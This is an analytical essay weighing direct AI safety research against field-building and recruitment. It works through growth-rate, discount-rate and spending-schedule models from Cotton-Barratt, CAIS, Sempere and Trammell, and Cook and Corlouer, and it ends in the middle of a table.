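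As in the ceiling calculation above, bringing growth forward is most valuable while a movement is young, and its value falls as the movement nears its full size.

Cotton-Barratt applied it to effective altruism, with 3,000 members who each did $5,000 of direct work a year and a movement that gained ten people a day. At that rate, one new member brings future growth forward by a tenth of a day. Cotton-Barratt cut this to a fortieth of a day, because joining is only the last of many steps, and multiplied it by an eventual $10 billion of direct work a year to get about $700,000. Cotton-Barratt then lowered the estimate to $300,000, or 60 years of an average member's direct work, because later work is worth less and some people would have done something useful anyway.

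The $10 billion is an average over very different futures, and the largest of them account for most of it. Cotton-Barratt's median was $3 billion. With that figure and the same deductions, a new member is worth about $90,000, or 18 years of direct work. Cotton-Barratt admitted that the inputs were his own guesses, but said he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A reader who commented when the Global Priorities Project published the paper said such an error would not be surprising, and doubted that the movement could become very large.

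The model also separates publicity, which raises awareness, from advocacy, which improves inclination. Suppose that in a population of a billion, only the 72,000 people whose inclination is at least 3.8 standard deviations above average will ever join. If a slightly better reputation lowers the threshold to 3.7, another 35,000 will join. An engineer who teaches her course badly could therefore hurt the field's reputation and put off future members, and a count of recruits would not show that damage. Cotton-Barratt's general advice was to avoid hostility and needless controversy.

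The paper gave different advice for global poverty and existential risk. Anti-poverty charities could already point to well-tested programmes, so Cotton-Barratt thought a little more effort should go into growth. Existential risk had few such programmes, and the lack of credible research was holding back the growth of interest. Cotton-Barratt therefore counted research in that field as recruitment, and advised people to choose the most convincing research even if other work would have a bigger direct effect.

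In 2015, an engineer who followed this advice would have run the experiment and counted it partly as recruitment. The reason for doing so is weaker now, because one more sound experiment adds less to the field's credibility than it did when there was hardly any safety research. Safety research now appears regularly at the main machine-learning conferences, as 80,000 Hours notes, and several governments have set up institutes to work on AI risk. The engineer now has to judge whether the field is still young, which depends on an eventual size that nobody knows.

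### The argument from cheap recruits

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes a current version of this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Wage allowed two years to find a recruit, but Bergal supposes that a little time may be enough to get an equally talented friend into direct work for life. If you then return to your own work, you have almost doubled your lifetime contribution.

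She points out that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easy such friends are to persuade. Most of her evidence is about persuasion. It includes surveys in which most respondents named a programme her team funded among the main influences on their careers. She concludes that fairly simple programmes reliably change what people work on.

Bergal's argument requires much less growth than Wage's or Ord's. The growth doesn't have to compound, so the friend needn't recruit anyone. If a few weeks of effort produce a career, recruiting is better than direct research even when newcomers have only a few years to be useful. The argument does depend on a high yield per hour of recruiting, which people can try to measure.

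80,000 Hours has tried to measure this for BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has in effect produced 100 careers with a staff of seven. Even if it had employed seven people from the start, they would have worked about 35 years in total, which gives nearly three careers for each year of work. The break-even rates in the worked calculation ran from 0.013 to 0.40 recruits a year. BlueDot would reach the highest of these rates even if its courses had made those 1,000 people only 1.4% more likely to join.

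That is a wide margin, but some of it is doubtful. By 80,000 Hours' own count, the whole field had a little over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, so BlueDot's alumni would make up most of it. Either the two figures use different definitions of the field, or nearly everyone who enters takes the course at some point, including people who had already decided to enter. The 10% figure is an assumption, and other programmes can claim some of the credit for the same careers. The calculation also leaves out the time of the course facilitators, who could have spent it on other work. And it gives an average over everything BlueDot has done, while someone thinking of joining needs to know how much an eighth staff member would add.

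In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal writes that many marginal hires at organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found a capacity-building organisation or help to shape one early on, and would have more impact if they did. A marginal hire is a borderline candidate, whose absence would affect the employer least. She says that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work and is reporting her intuition. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told her that he didn't know how many of these people had the ability to do this, but that those who did should strongly consider it. He said that the kind of reasoning that would have kept people from working on MATS in its early days had looked wrong in hindsight. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors, and it began as a part-time project by Stanford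 students.

There is better evidence that field-building is short of people. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 as other kinds of fellows, according to 80,000 Hours. The policy institute IAPS had thousands of applicants for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. If the field has so many researchers that each new one adds less, but this is not true of recruiters, the next capable person adds more as a recruiter, whatever the field's growth rate.

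But the same review says that employers often see a large gap between their best candidate and their second best, and sometimes can't fill a post at all. This makes it more valuable to find good people, but also more damaging to lose someone who is already doing research. Bergal's advice suits people whom employers could easily replace, and they may not be the people best able to found an organisation.

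The two sources are less independent than they look. Bergal's team funds 80,000 Hours, which approvingly quotes her view of marginal hires, and both work in field-building. 80,000 Hours does list drawbacks of field-building, including that people generally find it easier to move into it from direct work than the other way. An engineer who is unsure could therefore start with research and keep both options open.

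### Objections about where recruits end up

Several readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* doubted that the average recruit is worth having, and one of them asked about AI timelines. Bergal replied that timelines count somewhat against working with high-school students, but that many other people, including some at university, do useful work within a year of getting involved. In the worked calculation, if newcomers would arrive anyway and the deadline is three years away, a recruit who needs one year of training is worth 1.5 research-years, and one who needs two is worth 0.7. Her observation therefore matters a good deal if it holds for typical recruits as well as the quickest.

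Another reader asked why someone with ten years' experience in public health or feeding the homeless should give it up for AI safety, and said they had met dozens of people who felt pressured to do so. Others replied that the field needs managers, recruiters and operations staff as well as researchers, and that two doctors with public-health backgrounds were doing exceptional work in it. Two examples don't show whether most such moves are worthwhile. The benefit of recruiting someone is also reduced by the value of what they would have done otherwise, which none of the calculations above subtracts.

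A more serious worry is that programmes meant for safety also supply people to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. One commenter answered with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. A commenter from MATS said that its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1, and guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers.

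The reply depends on that guess and on the ratio being the right measure. If the speed of capabilities research is what matters, adding 500 people to it does harm no matter how many join safety research. Another commenter objected that some safety research makes present systems reliable enough to deploy without solving the problem for much stronger ones. A researcher who does that kind of work may count as a safety recruit and still bring the danger closer.

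Someone else argued that capacity-building may have done more harm than good if it is blamed for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all, loosely speaking, came out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. A commenter, Habryka, replied that anyone who counts costs this broadly must do the same for benefits, including a long public record of concern about AI that people now draw on. Bergal agreed, and doubted that the companies had brought advanced AI forward by enough to matter more than the movement's existence. She expected any such effect to be much smaller in future because so many others now invest in AI.

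Habryka did not think this settled whether to recruit. In his view, some capacity-building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad, and the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. If he is right, the engineer can learn very little from an average over all recruits, and she would do better to find out where people who take courses like hers go to work.

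## The case for doing research now because the field is growing

If the field doubles every few years, someone will eventually do most of the work left undone today. An experiment that would fill a gap this year may duplicate another lab's work in ten years.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and runs courses, workshops and competitions, has quantified the resulting preference for early work. In 2023 it published cost-effectiveness models of seven programmes that try to bring people into technical safety research. By default, a research-year in these models loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. CAIS justifies that figure mainly by how fast research fields grow.

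### The quality-adjusted research year

CAIS measures everything in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 50 forty-hour weeks of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning and at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to mislead them. CAIS uses weights to convert other work into QARYs. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

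*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the part of the work that deals with students, gives the formula for each participant:

QARYs = role weight × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt, from year 0 to year 60.

A programme's benefit is the total for its participants minus what they would have produced without it, so the unit counts only counterfactual gains.

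In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That comes to 1.16 QARYs per student, or 58 per $1 million, before any time discount. With a discount of 20% a year, each scientist's 58 years of work are worth only 2.9 present research-years, and the programme produces 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

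### What a 20% discount rate does

At a 20% annual discount rate, a research-year in eight years is worth 0.8^8, or 0.17, of one today, so one research-year today equals about six then. A student about to enter the third year of university would take roughly eight years to finish a PhD. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, a research-year today is worth only 0.23 of one in eight years. CAIS considers even a 30% discount rate plausible, which would make a research-year today worth about 17 in eight years.

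A 20% rate also caps any recruit's value at 5 present research-years, because the yearly values 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on never add up to more than that, however long the career. Someone who starts research in eight years is worth at most 0.84 of a present research-year, so the engineer should spend the year on her experiment even if she were certain to recruit that person by field-building instead. A graduate student who could start in two years would be worth up to 3.2, so the break-even rate is 0.31 such recruits per year of field-building.

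The programmes in the models cost very different amounts, so CAIS compares them by QARYs per $1 million. The two direct research rows show hypothetical grants to people who would otherwise work on topics irrelevant to safety.

| Programme | Whom it reaches | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | High-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course | Undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
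| Direct research: one PhD student for five years | – | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | Undergraduates and PhD students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Direct research: one scientist for a year | – | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | Working researchers and PhD students | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large conference | Working researchers and PhD students | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
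| Safety social at NeurIPS | Working researchers and PhD students | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The ranking of the programmes depends a good deal on how the models treat time. Before CAIS adjusts for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving AI, the stipends yield 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge yields 5,500. After the adjustments, the challenge is slightly ahead. The student group yields 2,800 before the adjustments, compared with 200 for the scientist, but is slightly behind after them. When CAIS varies only the discount rate, a higher rate favours programmes for professionals over programmes for students. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high rates, because some of its members are already doing PhDs, and joint last at very low rates. Atlas, whose participants are the youngest, loses most from a high rate.

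All seven programmes are field-building, so a high discount rate favours not only research over recruitment but also recruiting people who can start soon over training people who can't. All three programmes for professionals do better than paying the scientist. On these figures, the engineer should organise a workshop for machine-learning researchers, who could change topic next month, before she considers her course or her experiment.

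These figures depend heavily on rough assumptions, though. CAIS describes most of its inputs as first-pass guesses, and says that a programme's value could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. The estimate for the social event counts almost half a research-year for each of its roughly 300 attendees. The scientist in the table has ten times the average ability in machine learning. For a scientist of average ability, direct research would yield 17 instead of 170.

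### From growth to a discount rate

CAIS argues that subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Good research makes more difference while a topic is neglected, and someone who joins a field of 3 researchers has more say in its direction than someone who joins a field of 300. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. CAIS considers it reasonable to imagine that this subfield would now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. As the worked calculation showed, crowding alone would justify a 20% discount only if the field grew by about 38% a year. If growth is slower, the rest of the discount has to come from the head start.

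Later figures suggest that the subfield grew much faster than the example implies. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers by topic at five leading AI conferences and found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, an average growth rate of 177% a year. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Scopus database and found fewer publications but similar growth, from 3 in 2022 to 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. If an earlier start had moved the whole curve forward by a year, the subfield would now be nearly three times as large, rather than 20% larger. These counts exaggerate growth because some researchers adopt a fashionable term for work they were already doing, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

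More likely, most of the growth did not depend on when the subfield began. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the demand for this research to the spread of large language models, although they don't test that. Starting the subfield earlier would not have made those models arrive sooner. At the observed pace, the subfield grows 20% in about nine weeks, so if a year's head start would have made it 20% larger, it would have put the subfield only nine weeks ahead. CAIS's guess may well be right, but if so, the founders of mechanistic interpretability caused only a small part of its growth.

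The reward also depends on how early someone starts. If three people start a year sooner and make a field of 300 a fifth larger, each has added 20 researchers, but if it takes 600 people to make a field of 6,000 a fifth larger, each has added two. The engineer is closer to the second case unless she starts a new topic, and new topics often fail to grow. Of the 223 topics that Khanbayov and Kurban tracked from 2022, only 30 tripled their yearly number of papers by 2025. Even among the 71 that showed early signs of taking off, only 19 tripled. CAIS could choose mechanistic interpretability as an example because it succeeded.

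A single topic can also grow much faster than the field. At the pace of those conference papers, a topic goes from 3 researchers to 300 in four and a half years, while a field growing at 21% a year takes 24 years to do the same. The engineer may have good reason to hurry if her experiment belongs to a topic that is about to attract many more researchers. But a student who starts in eight years can choose a different topic that has only three researchers then. The growth of subfields therefore supports a high discount rate on particular research ideas, but it supports one for safety research as a whole only if neglected and important topics run out.

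### Counting the same recruits twice

According to the head-start argument, early research is valuable partly because it attracts people to the field. Suppose the engineer's experiment this year yields one research-year of findings and also draws in people who do five research-years of work that nobody would otherwise have done. The same experiment eight years from now yields the same findings but attracts nobody, because the field is already well known. The early experiment is then worth six times as much as the late one, which is about what a discount rate of 20% a year implies.

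Someone might accept that rate and then add the five research-years as a further benefit of doing research now. The early experiment would then appear to be worth eleven late ones, although it is still worth six. The CAIS models avoid this because they include no further recruits drawn in by participants or by the paid scientist. But anyone who combined the models' 20% with the earlier calculation of recruits who recruit could easily make this mistake.

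In this example, five-sixths of the value of early research comes from recruitment. If the engineer's course would bring in more than five research-years of equally good work over the same period, the argument for hurrying supports running the course instead. A head start is a reason to begin with whatever attracts good people most effectively, which could be research, a course or a workshop. Crowding is a separate reason to do research early, because it lowers the value of later work whether or not early experiments attract newcomers.

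But crowding depends on other people continuing to recruit. Suppose that field-builders cause half of the field's 21% growth and all of them switch to research. Growth would then fall to about 10% a year, and the yearly loss from crowding in the worked calculation would fall from 12.5% to about 6.5%. A funder that supports much of the field-building can't ignore this effect, though one engineer can, because her own choice hardly changes the growth rate.

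### Early papers and the direction of a field

CAIS's other claim, that early researchers shape what follows, has some support from citation studies. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested a model in which papers attract new citations roughly in proportion to those they already have. The model predicts that the first papers on a subject will continue to be cited more than later ones, largely regardless of content, because early authors have little else to cite. Among 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, the earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each and the second tenth averaged 26.

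Papers on adult neural stem cells, however, showed no clear first-mover advantage. Newman attributed this to the topic being a branch of an established field, so its first authors were not the only ones to cite. Much AI safety research may be in the same position within machine learning. Citations also measure attention, not usefulness. If early papers attract attention whatever they contain, a mistaken one can influence the field as much as a good one, and misdirect it.

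A field may also become harder to redirect as it grows. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects and compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000, so in larger fields the same papers tend to remain the most cited. The study also measured how much new papers disrupt earlier work, based on whether later authors cite a paper without its predecessors. The share of new papers that are disruptive falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

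Chu and Evans found that a field's size mattered even after they allowed for time, though they could not rule out other causes. If they are right, a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and grows by 21% annually has about twelve years before it reaches 10,000 and becomes noticeably harder to redirect. This favours doing good research now. It also suggests a drawback of recruiting that the worked calculation left out, since each newcomer's papers make it harder for other new ideas to get noticed. But a field with fewer than 1,000 papers a year is still easy to redirect, so its researchers need not rush to publish before they know what is worth saying.

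### Scenarios that leave no time for later effort

*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, by Cotton-Barratt, argues that uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is a reason to prioritize early work. If it is forty years away, many people will work on its safety before then. If it is ten years away, far fewer will, and people who start in twenty years will be too late. Today's researchers are therefore a larger share of those who can help if it arrives early, and because returns diminish, each of them does more good in that case. Cotton-Barratt presented this as a partial correction to Ord's advice to put growth first.

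The two opposite results in the worked calculation come from how the paper models the supply of labour. In the first model, which holds other people's work fixed, the value of extra work on the early scenario, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios, each a median guess:

- 0.22 for how likely the early scenario is compared with the later one
- 1.5 for how well today's research fits the early scenario compared with the later one
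- 10 for how much more work the later scenario will receive in total

Their product is 3.3, which favours the early scenario. In the second model, where work attracts more work, the value of one more unit depends on the percentage it adds to past work. The median guess was that the later scenario had received three times as much past work, so a unit adds three times as large a percentage in the early scenario. But 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which is below 1 and so favours the later scenario.

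Neither simplified model contains an explicit growth rate, but the first implies one through its total-work ratio of 10. If AI arrives after 20 years in the early scenario and after 45 in the later one, a field growing by about 9% a year would do ten times as much total work by the later date as by the earlier one. At 21% a year it would do about 120 times as much, and the advantage of the early scenario would rise from 3.3 to 40. No field could grow that fast for 45 years, since it would end up more than 5,000 times as large, but even a few extra percentage points of growth change the answer considerably. The other guesses also change it considerably. One of the five people who estimated the total-work ratio put it at 1.4 instead of 10, which would reverse the first model's result.

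The estimate of likelihood is probably the most out of date. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive within two decades as in the five decades after that. Someone who now considers an early and a late scenario equally likely, and keeps the other guesses, gets 15 from the first model and 3 from the second. Both results favour the early scenario, even though the second model includes the assumption that work attracts more work.

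This doesn't mean that everyone should do research. Cotton-Barratt thought that work on the later scenario is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should choose such work with that in mind. Research on early scenarios and recruitment for later ones can therefore happen at the same time. Leaving recruitment until all the urgent research is done would be a mistake, because a field can't grow as much in its last two years as it would have in ten.

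Forethought accepts that early scenarios are more neglected, but argues that later ones give money, researchers and knowledge more time to compound. Its note estimates that effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply resources by between two and six over the eight years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. The same growth forecast can support different choices for researchers and funders. Forethought still finds it plausible that experienced researchers who work on preventing an AI takeover and can start at once should focus on the earlier date. It thinks funders should focus on a date closer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry.

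### Better models and better concepts

CAIS acknowledges that some people would reject its 20% figure for reasons close to Ord's point about nearsightedness, since later researchers will have better models and concepts. That advantage could offset the loss from delay. If crowding and lost head starts reduce the value of research by 20% each year, but better tools and ideas make each research-year 25% more useful, then a research-year is worth the same now as a year later (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

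In reply, CAIS argued in 2023 that deep learning, and language models in particular, looked increasingly likely to lead to AGI, so researchers could study deception and power-seeking on a small scale in existing systems. It also expected benchmarks and evaluation methods to remain useful if the way people build AI changed. This reply is stronger than any available when Ord wrote in 2014, but it applies better to tests that researchers can run on any model than to detailed findings about one model.

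*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* suggests another reason current models might stay useful. Most of the value of safety work done before human effort stops mattering may come from experiments on models no more capable than today's best. If so, researchers would gain little by waiting for better models, and a good set of experiments on present ones could remain in use for years. The essay presents this as an extreme case and recommends favouring methods that have principled reasons to work on much stronger systems.

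Others expect AI systems to do most of the important safety research shortly before the critical moment. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, but grants that the view has some logic. If AI comes to dominate alignment research, working out how to get safe and useful research from AI may be better than solving today's problems by hand.

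How much the engineer's experiment then matters depends on whether AI labour adds to human research or builds on it. Suppose people do 6,000 research-years of work and AI systems then do the equivalent of 60,000. If the two simply add up, one more human research-year raises the total by one part in 66,000. If the AI systems build on the human work, so that 1% more human research makes their output 1% greater, the extra year raises the total by one part in 6,000, which is eleven times as much. The larger effect could come from a set of tests that AI systems keep using in their research, but a finding about the quirks of one model probably has the smaller effect.

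## Models that compute when to stop building and start spending

A large funder can divide its people and money between recruitment and research, and change the division every year. Economists have standard methods for working out when to shift from one to the other, and two groups have applied them to movements like AI safety. In Nuño Sempere and Philip Trammell's model, growth depends on how much a movement recruits and how fast its members leave. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer instead let the user enter the growth rate, which makes its effect on the schedule easier to see.

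### A movement with labour and money

Sempere and Trammell model a movement with members, money, and no fixed end date. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money for the movement. Money can pay for direct work or recruitment, or it can stay invested. In one of the model's two versions, the movement can also hire outsiders at the market wage. The best schedule produces the most total value, with later value discounted.

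Sempere's draft of March 2021 gives a law of motion for labour, an equation for how the number of members changes. In slightly simpler notation it is

dL/dt = −d × L + b × (M^a × R^(1−a))^s

L is the number of members, and d is the share who die or drift away each year. R is the number of members who recruit, M is the money spent on recruitment, and a is the weight of money relative to labour. The factor b is how easy recruiting is, which can change over time. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, gives recruitment diminishing returns. When s is 0.5, doubling both the recruiters and their budget brings in 41% more recruits.

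The number of people who leave the field rises in proportion to its size, but the number of recruits rises more slowly, so growth slows. Suppose a field of 600 people loses 10% of them a year and recruits 186, for net growth of 21%. If the number of recruits rises with the square root of the field's size, the field has about 2,000 people after ten years and is growing by 7% a year. It would have had about 4,000 if growth had stayed at 21%. The field levels off just below 5,800 people, when the number of recruits matches the number of people leaving.

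The main results apply to a movement that is "patient", which means that

δ < r − γη

Here δ is the yearly discount on future results, including any preference for sooner over later and the yearly risk that the movement loses its money, changes its values or ends in a catastrophe. The return on invested money is r, and γ is the yearly growth in what a worker can produce. The parameter η measures how sharply the value of extra direct work falls as the total grows, and is different from the returns exponent in the worked calculation. When η is 0, the value doesn't fall at all. When it is 1, every doubling of direct work is worth the same, and above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before. So a movement is patient if its investments earn enough to make up for the risks of waiting and for the lower value of extra work once more productive workers have done much of the most valuable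 work.

Sempere and Trammell find that, under reasonable assumptions about diminishing returns to recruitment, the number of members in a patient movement approaches a constant, as do the shares of members who recruit and who do direct work. Spending on the two activities keeps growing, but at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. They call a movement "Ponzi-esque" if nearly all the money goes to recruitment.

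A calculation with the equation shows why the share of recruiters settles. Suppose wages are flat, investments earn 6% a year and 5% of members leave each year. Each year of a recruit's work is worth 11% less than the year before, so all of that work together is worth about nine years of a member's time today. Adding a recruiter is therefore worthwhile if she brings in at least 0.11 recruits a year, the break-even recruitment rate. With a at 0.4 and s at 0.5, the number of recruits an extra recruiter adds falls to that rate when about 14% of members recruit. If 10% of members leave each year, the share rises to 19% because the movement has more people to replace, even though each recruit is worth less.

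Sempere added in a comment that the constant size depends on harsh diminishing returns, which extra money can't overcome. A movement could keep growing if it could always buy one more recruit, or if every recruiter could always find one more person. Sempere's March 2021 draft is an intermediate case, in which size levels off only if neither wages nor the ease of recruiting has a trend. If wages rise by 3% a year and the recruitment budget rises with them, the movement in the draft's example grows by 1.2% a year indefinitely.

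Growth of 21% a year therefore belongs to a movement's early phase, and the draft has a tentative rule for when that phase should end. A movement should spend on recruitment until the return falls to what its investments earn, for example from 10% a year to 6%. If it has too little money to reach that point immediately and can't borrow, it should first spend nearly all its money on recruitment and grow fast. This resembles Ord's advice to grow first, but the time to change course depends on the return from recruitment instead of a set date. Applying the rule requires knowing the return on the last dollar spent on recruitment, which the field's growth rate doesn't reliably show. If most newcomers would have come anyway, a field could grow by 21% a year while the return on recruitment spending was below 6%.

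### Steady losses and costly recruits

Charles He, commenting on Sempere and Trammell's summary of the model, objected that its result depends on assuming that members leave at a steady rate and that only active, costly recruitment replaces them. He doubted that either assumption had much evidence behind it. He argued that many people had found effective altruism through online writing or by seeing its direct work, and that other movements seemed to have grown geometrically for some time without expensive recruiting. He also thought long-run results had little bearing on a movement about twelve years old, and warned against turning assumptions into doctrine by writing them as equations.

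Sempere replied that the losses have empirical support, citing data on people whose values had drifted away from effective altruism. He added that in versions of the model where members multiplied without recruiting, it was still best in the long run for none of them to work mainly to earn money for the movement. This answers the doubt about losses but doesn't defend the constant size, because members who multiply by themselves could keep the movement growing.

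The equation in the draft allows for spontaneous growth, since −d can be replaced by a positive number. If this growth is faster than any that recruitment can sustain, membership grows at the spontaneous rate and the share of recruiters falls towards zero. But the −d term is proportional to the number of members, so each extra member still leads to more. The equation has no term for people who take up AI safety because of the news, and who would have done so whether the field had 600 members or 6,000.

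Another of the draft's results is that the best number of recruiters and the best recruitment budget don't depend on how many members the movement starts with. This suggests that a movement that doubled overnight should keep the same number of recruiters and give all the newcomers other work. The result holds because the movement can hire at the market wage, which fixes the value of a recruit. But for AI safety organisations that sometimes can't fill a post, a wave of newcomers would make each further recruit less valuable, so the best number of recruiters would probably fall.

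Michael Dickens, another commenter, pointed out that movements lose money too, because donors leave and charities change their aims. Trammell answered that this would lower r by the rate of loss, leave the form of the results unchanged, and make it more plausible that a real movement is impatient.

The AI safety movement may well be impatient already. If investments earn 6%, productivity grows by 2% and η is 1, a movement is patient only if δ is below 4%. Ord's 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within five years comes to about 4.4% a year. If the movement's resources stop mattering at that point, this risk alone pushes δ above the limit. With a return of 8.5%, the limit is 6.5%, which leaves about two percentage points for all other risks combined. So the long-run constants may describe a period in which the field doesn't expect its resources to still be useful. Sempere and Trammell also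 acknowledge that they don't cover a movement that can lower δ by reducing existential risk, which is the aim of AI safety work.

Their model also leaves out two benefits of direct work mentioned earlier: it can attract new members and make later work more efficient. Daniel Eth raised the first in a comment, and Trammell agreed that it might be important. Both omissions lower the model's estimate of the value of direct work relative to recruitment.

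### Capacity that grows and work that goes out of date

Cook and Corlouer start from an uncertain deadline, the arrival of AGI. Their main model is about how a funder should spend money. An alternate model covers a broader stock of "things that grow", including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. A community can leave this capacity to grow, or use it up on direct work that helps at once but soon goes out of date. They call this "crunching". With K for capacity, x for the capacity used up per year, and C for the stock of direct work that is still useful, the equations are

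dK/dt = r(t) × K − x

dC/dt = c(t) × x^η − 0.5 × C

chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(C − σ)))

As in the worked calculation, η is the returns exponent and is set at 0.3. The 0.5 means that 39% of the stock of direct work, such as putting safety measures on today's AI systems, becomes useless each year. The factor c(t) falls over time, to no less than 0.5, as more groups compete to influence AI developers. The constants κ and σ determine how hard it is to succeed. In the middle case, using up half of all capacity in one year would give a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived then.

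The best schedule maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible AGI arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. Any capacity still unused when AGI arrives is wasted, unless there is a warning shortly beforehand.

The model assumes that unspent capacity grows at a rate r(t), which starts at 40% a year and falls towards 20%. Cook and Corlouer expected growth to slow partly because some of the capacity is money, whose returns they also expected to fall. With their settings for how fast the rate falls, unspent capacity becomes more than 17 times as large in ten years. Headcount growth since 2015 is only a partial check on whether 40% was realistic, because capacity also includes skill and trust.

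For a median AGI date of 2030, which was 8 years away in 2022, the best schedule uses up between 5% and 10% of capacity a year on direct work. For medians of 2040 and 2050, which were 18 and 28 years away, it uses up no more than about 3%. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, between the 8-year and 18-year cases. The best rate for the next few years also depends on how the forecast spreads probability over time. Cook and Corlouer fitted curves that start at zero in 2022, and they note that giving more weight to AGI within a few years would raise early spending.

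These percentages are rough. Cook says he spent at least five minutes choosing each input, and sometimes no more. His follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), tests what happens if someone plans for the wrong date. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. In the middle case, switching from the wrong forecast's schedule to the right one's raised the discounted chance of success by 18% or 45%, depending on which forecast was right. Changing the probability given to one of the forecasts by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

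The 3% is not the share of people who should do research, because direct work uses up capacity in these equations. The term −x permanently removes that capacity from the stock. In reality, an engineer who runs an experiment still has her skills the next year, and they have probably improved. The field loses the growth she would have produced by recruiting or training others instead.

If capacity grows by 20% a year, a field that puts 15% of its people into direct work gives up 3 percentage points of growth, roughly the same loss as using up 3% of its capacity. By the same conversion, the 5% to 10% recommended for a 2030 median is equivalent to putting 25% to 50% of people into direct work. If capacity grows by 40%, half as many people would produce the same losses. A model that measured the loss this way would have a different best schedule, probably with more direct work, because research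 would reduce capacity less. Cook adds in the follow-up that many activities that look like crunching may also build capacity, for instance by teaching people skills they will need when AGI is close.

### Spending that peaks after the most likely date

In all of these results, direct work peaks after the most likely year for AGI. A commenter found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it was absurd enough to show that one of the model's assumptions is wrong. Cook and Corlouer thought it understandable as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI arriving falls.

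Two neighbouring years illustrate their explanation. Suppose that capacity grows by 20% a year and that AGI is 10% less likely to arrive next year than this year. A unit of capacity used now gives one unit of work this year. If the community waits, it has 1.2 units to use next year, when AGI is 0.9 times as likely to arrive. The product is 1.08, or 1.06 after the 2% discount, so waiting is better. In the most likely year for AGI, the probability is neither rising nor falling, so waiting one more year brings nearly the full 20% gain, and spending should still be rising. Because returns diminish within each year, it is better to spend some capacity throughout than to save it all for one date.

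The most likely year is also well before the median, because the fitted curves rise quickly and have long tails. The figures below follow from the dates that Cook and Corlouer entered.

| Median date | Most likely year | Chance that AGI has arrived by then | Steepest later fall in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2024 | 11% | 14% a year |
| 2040 | 2027 | 13% | 6% a year |
| 2050 | 2033 | 17% | 4% a year |

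In the middle case, a community that spends most after 2027 has an 87% chance of still being in time in 2027, so the result is less strange than the commenter feared. But the last column raises a different problem, because capacity never grows by less than 20% a year and the probability of arrival never falls that fast. By the two-year comparison, the community should therefore keep increasing its direct work for as long as the calculation runs. The increase must eventually stop because of the third equation, in which extra work adds little once success is almost certain.

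The objection is stronger if someone is fairly sure of the date. Suppose the forecast is a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, direct work helps only in the year people do it, and success never becomes so likely that extra work stops mattering. With η at 0.3 and the 2% discount, the peak of direct work depends on growth as follows.

| Growth of unused capacity | Delay of the peak after 2040 | Chance that AGI has arrived by the peak |
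|---|---|---|
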